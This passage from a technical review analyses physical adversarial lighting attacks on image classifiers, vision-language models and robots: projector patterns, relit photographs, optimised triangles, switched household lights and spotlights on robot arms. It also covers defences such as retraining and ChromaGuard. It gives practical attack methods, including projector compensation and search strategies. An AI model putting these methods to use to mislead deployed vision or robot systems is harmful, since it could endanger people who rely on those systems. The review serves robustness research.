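Jain and colleagues replaced half of their training images with attacked versions and retrained the last layer of each classifier. On scenes made to fool the original VGG-16, the retrained versions were at least 90.7% accurate, and their accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 98%.

Old attacks are an easy test, because the attacker can simply run the attack again. Jain and colleagues therefore attacked each retrained classifier afresh on 232 images, much as Venkatesh and colleagues did with traffic signs:

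| Retrained on | VGG-16: sign steps | VGG-16: raw steps | VGG-16: Carlini-Wagner | ResNet-50: sign steps | ResNet-50: raw steps | ResNet-50: Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 0.547 | 0.685 | 0.483 | 0.469 | 0.612 | 0.698 |
| Sign steps | 0.797 | 0.871 | 0.819 | 0.500 | 0.331 | 0.698 |
| Raw steps | 0.836 | 0.910 | 0.797 | 0.771 | 0.569 | 0.862 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.884 | 0.918 | 0.879 | 0.733 | 0.586 | 0.711 |

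Every retrained VGG-16 resisted all three attacks better than the original, including attacks it had not trained on. The results for ResNet-50 are mixed. The paper's table of fresh attacks on ResNet-50 repeats the VGG-16 figures for the original network, so the first row here uses ResNet-50's figures from the full set of 3,670 test images. Compared with those figures, all three retrained networks did worse against raw steps. Two of the differences could be chance in a sample of 232, but the fall from 0.612 to 0.331 is too large to be chance.

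All of these images are renderings of ShapeNet models, and the test uses the same 12 classes as the training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the retrained networks would recognise a real bus at an unusual angle. It also doesn't test changes in lighting.

Retraining raised their car detector's mean average precision on attacked street scenes from 65.9 to 72.8, but lowered it on unaltered scenes from 99.4 to 84.7.

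Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues also retrained their steering network, using 24,000 frames that included the adversarial objects. The old attacks then had almost no effect, with path errors of 1,250, 1,307 and 1,419 on the three routes. The team next trained a more robust version using frames that also showed the objects in random positions, and searched for new colours and positions from several starting points. The new attacks raised this version's error from 1,648 to 2,707 on the right turn and from 1,353 to 1,808 on the left turn, but had no effect on the straight route.

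## Lighting attacks on real scenes, vision-language models and robots

To use an optimised light in a real scene, someone must reproduce it with a lamp or projector, which can't produce every light that a program can describe. A lamp has a maximum power and a limited range of colours, and it can only add light to what is already in the room. The surface then reflects some colours better than others, and cameras differ in how they convert the reflected light into pixel values.

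### From projector to pixel

Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, measured these effects and built them into an attack called OPAD. A projector shines a pattern on an object and a camera photographs it. For each pixel, their model is:

x = V · M(q) + b

- q is the colour the computer sends to the projector, with three values between 0 and 1.
- M is the projector's response, which converts each value into an actual brightness.
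- V is a 3 by 3 matrix that describes how strongly the projector's red, green and blue light affect each of the camera's colour channels after reflection.
- b is the colour that the pixel gets from the other light in the room.

The model uses the same M for every pixel but a separate V and b for each one. Six photographs of the scene are enough to estimate the whole model.

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to q is Vᵀg, with each colour multiplied by the slope of M. For a single colour channel with V = 0.5, b = 0.1 and M(q) = q², the pixel at q = 0.5 is 0.225 and the derivative ∂x/∂q is 0.5, so a pixel gradient of −3 becomes a gradient of −1.5 with respect to q.

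The model also implies that the projector can set this pixel only to values from 0.1 to 0.6. If a pixel attack requires 0.4, the correct input is 0.77. An attacker who ignores the model and adds the desired change of 0.175 to the input raises the pixel only to 0.328, which achieves 59% of the intended change.

More light in the room shrinks the range of values the projector can give the pixel. If the other light becomes ten times stronger and the camera reduces its exposure to a fifth, then b = 0.2 and V = 0.1, so the projector can only move the pixel between 0.2 and 0.3.

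OPAD optimises the change in the camera's picture, so the gradient passes only through the network and not through the projector model. It takes an ordinary PGD or FGSM step on the pixels, then uses the measured projector model to convert the result into projector inputs, clips them to their permitted range, and converts them back. Under that model, the projector can always produce the clipped picture, though this may not be the producible picture nearest to the unclipped one, because V mixes the colours.

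Gnanasambandam and colleagues made 64 targeted attacks on four real objects and two classifiers, and 31 worked. The attack succeeded in all 16 attempts on a cardigan, but only eight times on a ball, four on a mug and three on a teddy. They attribute the failures to optics, because shiny or strongly coloured surfaces limit how much the projector can change the picture. Results varied much less between the classifiers, with 17 successes against 14, which fits this explanation. But under their theory fabric should be easy to attack, so it doesn't explain the low success rate on the teddy if that was a soft toy.

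The measured model helped. OPAD succeeded in ten of 15 attacks on a book, while an earlier method that used one colour correction for the whole picture succeeded in three. An attack on a stop sign kept working when the camera's sensitivity changed, until the setting was so high that many pixels turned white. Gnanasambandam and colleagues suggest defending against these attacks by lighting important objects constantly or keeping their key features close to the camera's maximum brightness, but they did not test either idea.

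### A projector attack for many viewpoints

OPAD's model describes one camera position. *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) replaces this model with a Gaussian-splatting scene, fitted to photographs from 18 viewpoints, that includes the projector's response and the object's materials. Gradients pass through the scene to the projected pattern, which has 1.92 million values (800 by 800 pixels in three colours).

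The optimiser follows *SPAA*, but the normalised steps meant to fool the classifiers have length 3 instead of 2. As in *SPAA*, the update is printed with its sign reversed. A step of length 3, spread evenly over the pattern, changes each value by about half a level of an 8-bit image. Each attack averages its loss over all 18 views and three classifiers, and its 30 steps take 30 to 45 minutes on a laptop.

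Han and colleagues then projected the patterns on five real scenes and photographed them from 20 new viewpoints each:

| Attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| *SPAA* | 58.3% | 7.2% |
| *CAPAA* | 56.9% | 18.8% |
| *VIPA* | 74.9% | 32.0% |

The untargeted success rates are probably too high for all three. An attack counts as successful when the label differs from the one the classifier gave most often under plain grey light, so misclassifications that already occur at steep angles raise the rate without any attack. The targeted rates largely avoid this problem and show the larger relative improvement.

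The extra views improved the attack enough to justify using them. On three other scenes, increasing the number of views in the optimisation from one to 12 raised untargeted success from 50.7% to 82.8% and targeted success from 10.2% to 38.9%. The visible change also grew slightly, which may explain a little of the gain.

A renderer also has to match the real scene before its gradients are useful. *UniTexture* (2026) describes an attack that misleads robot-control models with optimised surface patterns. Before optimising a pattern, the attack fits the renderer's lights and materials to the robot's camera images and then holds them fixed, because it might otherwise exploit rendering errors. Each of the robot's two cameras gets its own light position. This is acceptable for designing a surface pattern, but an attacker who optimised the lights this way could get two different positions for a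 single real lamp.

### Relit photographs against vision-language models

Vision-language models process pictures together with text. Some, such as CLIP, score how well a caption fits a picture, while others write captions or answer questions. *Light as Deception* presents a gradient attack on three models of the second kind, called LightD. The relighting network IC-Light takes a photograph and a second image that describes the light, here a smooth blend between two colours. GPT-4o suggests the colours and the light's direction. The attack then takes sign-gradient steps in two stages:

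1. It adjusts seven numbers, which are the two colours and the balance between them.
2. It adjusts every pixel of the image that describes the light.

All the tests were digital, with 1,000 photographs from each data set. The share of questions that the model BLIP answered correctly fell from 86.5% to 58.3%, and BLIP-2's fell from 56.8% to 40.3%. For captions, the paper reports CIDEr, a score for agreement with captions written by people. Testing the stages separately on BLIP-2 shows how much the number of variables matters:

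| Light optimised | CIDEr score |
|---|---|
| None, original photographs | 1.330 |
| Seven numbers | 1.136 |
| Every pixel of the lighting image | 0.868 |
| Both | 0.811 |

Even the drop to 1.136 may not come from the optimisation, because the comparison leaves out photographs relit with GPT-4o's suggestions alone. GPT-4o was instructed to suggest colours that make objects hard to tell apart, so this starting light could already cause much of the drop, and could also make some pictures hard for people to interpret.

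The evidence that the pictures look natural is also weak. On the naturalness score NIQE, where lower is better, photographs that LightD altered to attack the captioning model CLIPCap scored 8.65, while the originals scored 9.53. Because the altered photographs scored as more natural than the originals, NIQE can't establish that their lighting looks normal. LightD's second stage also changes the lighting image pixel by pixel, which moves it away from what a lamp could produce.

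Liu, Ruan and colleagues used CMA to optimise 12 variables describing three lamps, which required rendering up to 4,000 relit versions of each photograph. They treated IC-Light, the diffusion model that does the relighting, as non-differentiable, but LightD computes gradients through it, so in principle they could have done the same. The obstacles are memory and time, because a diffusion model builds its output in many steps.

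### A coloured triangle

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, reduced the light to a single coloured triangle with nine variables: two for position, one for size, three for colour and three for the angles of its corners. They searched for the best values with a genetic algorithm, which ran for up to 200 generations. In each generation, it kept the best of 50 candidates, recombined them and made random changes. The attack needs the model's probabilities but no gradients.

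They tested it on the same 300 photographs and four versions of CLIP as Liu, Ruan and colleagues. The table gives the share of photographs each version classified correctly:

| Version of CLIP | Original | Three random lamps | Three optimised lamps | Optimised triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
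| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% | 11% |

Random lamps do between a third and three fifths as much damage as optimised ones. The comparison also favours the optimiser, because it could try thousands of lights per photograph. The best of 4,000 random lights would be a fairer baseline.

The triangle is the stronger attack on all four, but it may not behave like light. Zhao and colleagues give it a transparency of 0.5. If the program blends the triangle with the photograph normally, a blue triangle on a white wall halves the wall's red and green, as a half-transparent sticker would, whereas a blue lamp would only add blue. The triangle can also cover up to about 5% of a square picture, so part of its effect may come from hiding the object.

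The altered pictures also misled larger models built on the same image encoders. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about the pictures fell from 68% to 24%, and OpenFlamingo's fell from 45% to 3%.

Zhao and colleagues report that a search minimising the logarithm of the correct label's probability lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to 31%, compared with 44% for a search minimising the probability itself. Their algorithm selects parents by comparing candidates, and both measures always rank two candidates in the same order, so the two searches should be equivalent. Chance or some other difference in the settings must have caused the gap, so smaller differences in the paper deserve little weight.

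For the physical tests, Zhao and colleagues projected triangles with a flashlight and filmed the objects for five to seven seconds. They fixed the colour to one they had measured through the camera, which removed three of the nine variables. The videos include clear failures, such as a model calling a backpack a vase. The paper reports the share of frames that fooled the model in each example, but no success rate over all the objects tried. OpenAI CLIP was the easiest version to fool digitally and EVA-CLIP the hardest, but in these examples OpenAI CLIP was harder to fool than EVA-CLIP, so digital results apparently did not predict the effect of the real light well.

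### One light switch and a navigating robot

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, attacked simulated household robots that follow written instructions. Their static attack varies only the brightness of one global light, which stays constant during a run. In each iteration the robot makes two runs, one in slightly brighter light and one in slightly darker. The attack then moves the brightness by 0.05 in the direction that made the robot perform worse, occasionally reversing the direction at random. This is a sign step that uses a zeroth-order estimate of the gradient's sign.

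A second attack also switches the light on and off during the run. Before each move, it simulates the robot's next action under both settings and switches if that would turn the robot further from its goal. The table gives the share of previously successful runs that each attack made fail:

| Robot model and task | One random brightness | Static attack | With switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find an object | 23.2% | 60.4% | 96.2% |
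| SPOC, visit every room | 23.8% | 52.4% | 70.7% |
| FLaRe, find an object | 12.2% | 47.3% | 52.7% |
| FLaRe, fetch an object | 17.3% | 68.8% | 93.6% |
| FLaRe, visit every room | 15.1% | 57.5% | 74.8% |

SPOC also failed every fetching run under the static attack, but the percentages for that task fit a sample of only eight runs.

The static search may do little better than random trial and error. It stops at the first failure and gets two tries per iteration, while the random baseline gets only one try in total. If every try had the same independent chance of failure as one random brightness, about three to six tries would match the static attack in every row.

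Some of these failures may not depend on the light. The first row's 23.2% and 60.4% can't be shares of the same number of runs. They fit 23 of 99 and 64 of 106, which suggests that SPOC's results vary from run to run without any attack. Running each task several times under unchanged light would show how many failures come from this variation alone.

Li, Tang and colleagues tested the timing of the switches separately from their number. SPOC failed 85.9% of its object searches when the light switched at random moments, and 96.2% when it switched the same number of times at chosen moments. With at most three switches, also at chosen moments, the failure rate was 65.1%, barely above that of the static attack. The highest failure rates therefore depend on a light that can switch as often as the attack requires, which is very unlike ordinary household use.

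### A spotlight on a robot arm

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, attacked vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their attack, FLARE, varies a spotlight's hue, saturation, value, intensity, height and beam width. If intensity multiplies the colour, as it usually does, value and intensity both set the brightness, so only five of the six variables are independent.

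FLARE searches with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to pick promising settings to test next. It scores each setting by how far the arm strays from its normal path and whether the task fails. One search runs 300 trials and takes 4 to 14 hours.

In simulation, the model SmolVLA completed 81.2%, 89.4% and 58.4% of the tasks in three test suites under normal light. Random spotlights cut these rates to 15.4%, 7.8% and 22.4%, and optimised spotlights cut them to zero. Random spotlights alone therefore caused most of the drop in success. Optimisation had a larger effect on the arm's path, roughly doubling the average error in the first and third suites. The largest error in any run was 115.5 cm.

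As a defence, Watanabe and colleagues retrained the model on images with hue shifted by up to 180° in either direction and with varied saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The retrained model succeeded on 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2% of the tasks under optimised spotlights, about the same as under normal light.

But the retrained model had become robust by ignoring colour. With all colour removed from the camera images, it still completed 80.1%, 90.5% and 47.8% of the tasks, while the original model completed 0%, 10% and 0%. The simulated tasks did not reveal this weakness because they rarely require a robot to tell two objects apart by colour.

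The cost became visible on a real arm. In one task the robot put a red ball in a bin, and in another it had to choose between a red and a blue ball. A programmable lamp supplied the attack, and the cameras adjusted exposure and white balance automatically. The table gives SmolVLA's success rates:

| Training | One ball, normal light | One ball, attacked | Two colours, normal light | Two colours, attacked |
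|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.5% | 0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| All colour properties varied | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Hue left unchanged | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

When all colour properties varied, the robot's choice of ball was about as accurate as a coin toss. It picked up the wrong colour in 37 of its 41 failures under normal light.

The last row is ChromaGuard, Watanabe and colleagues' proposed defence. It varies everything except hue, so the robot can still use colour. The wide variation in the other properties also matters, because a version with narrower ranges succeeded in only 45.0% of attacked trials with two colours. On a harder choice between red and pink objects, ChromaGuard succeeded in 82.5% of trials under normal light and 72.5% under attack, compared with 65.0% and 20.0% for ordinary training.

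The evidence is weaker for a second model, π₀.₅. ChromaGuard raised the model's success rate under attack with two colours from 18.8% to 55.0%, but the model often chose the wrong ball under normal light, regardless of how it was trained.

ChromaGuard resisted coloured lamps even though it was not trained on shifted hues. The cameras' automatic white balance may have removed part of the colour before the model received the image. The physical attacks also used only red, green or blue light, and the lamp's settings stayed fixed during each trial. A harder test would use more colours and search specifically for ChromaGuard's weaknesses.

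### Why many of these attacks avoid gradients

| Attack | Light variables | Optimiser | Gradients | Real hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnanasambandam and colleagues | Projected pattern | PGD and FGSM | Yes | Yes |
| Liu, Ruan and colleagues | 12 | CMA | No | No |
| *Light as Deception* | 7, then a whole image | Sign steps | Yes | No |
| Li, Tang and colleagues | 1, plus switching times | Two-sided comparison | Sign estimated from two runs | No |
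| Zhao and colleagues | 9 | Genetic algorithm | No | Yes, selected examples |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 6 | Bayesian optimisation | No | Yes |
| *VIPA* | 1.92 million | Normalised steps | Yes | Yes |

Except for LightD's first stage, the attacks in this small group use black-box search when they have 12 variables or fewer, and gradients when they have thousands or more. But gradients can also be used with few variables. Zhang and colleagues optimised nine lighting coefficients with sign-gradient steps, and Venkatesh and colleagues found gradients useful with seven and 17 scene parameters.

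The four black-box attacks all have a step between the light and the loss that has no convenient derivative, such as a simulator, a diffusion model or the sharp edge of a triangle. Lack of access to the weights doesn't explain the choice, since the versions of CLIP and both navigation models are publicly available, and Watanabe and colleagues trained SmolVLA themselves. The attacks treat the models as black boxes to represent an attacker who has no access.

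A gradient would add almost nothing for the household robots, because with one variable it only shows whether to brighten or dim the light. A grid of 20 brightness values would cover the range more thoroughly. For the triangle, the derivative with respect to colour is easy to compute, but derivatives with respect to position, size and angles require a triangle with soft edges. A search could therefore sample the shape and optimise the colour by gradient. With IC-Light, if computing one gradient took as long as generating ten relit pictures, the budget of 4,000 pictures would allow 20 random starts with 20 gradient steps each.

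Robot arms are the hardest case because FLARE's score depends on a whole run of up to 520 time steps, so an exact gradient would have to pass through the model, the renderer and the physics at every step. Optimising the light to change the model's chosen movement in single camera images, then testing the result in full runs, would take less computation. This would still need a differentiable representation of the workspace. Random spotlights already cause most tasks to fail, so gradient-based optimisation would mainly be useful under tighter limits on the light.

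Black-box search can also run on the real equipment, an advantage that a better renderer can't fully match. Each real trial includes the lamp's true colours, the reflections in the room and the camera's corrections, which a gradient attack has to model first. Watanabe and colleagues made limited use of real trials, finding several candidate lights in simulation and keeping the one that worked best on the real arm.
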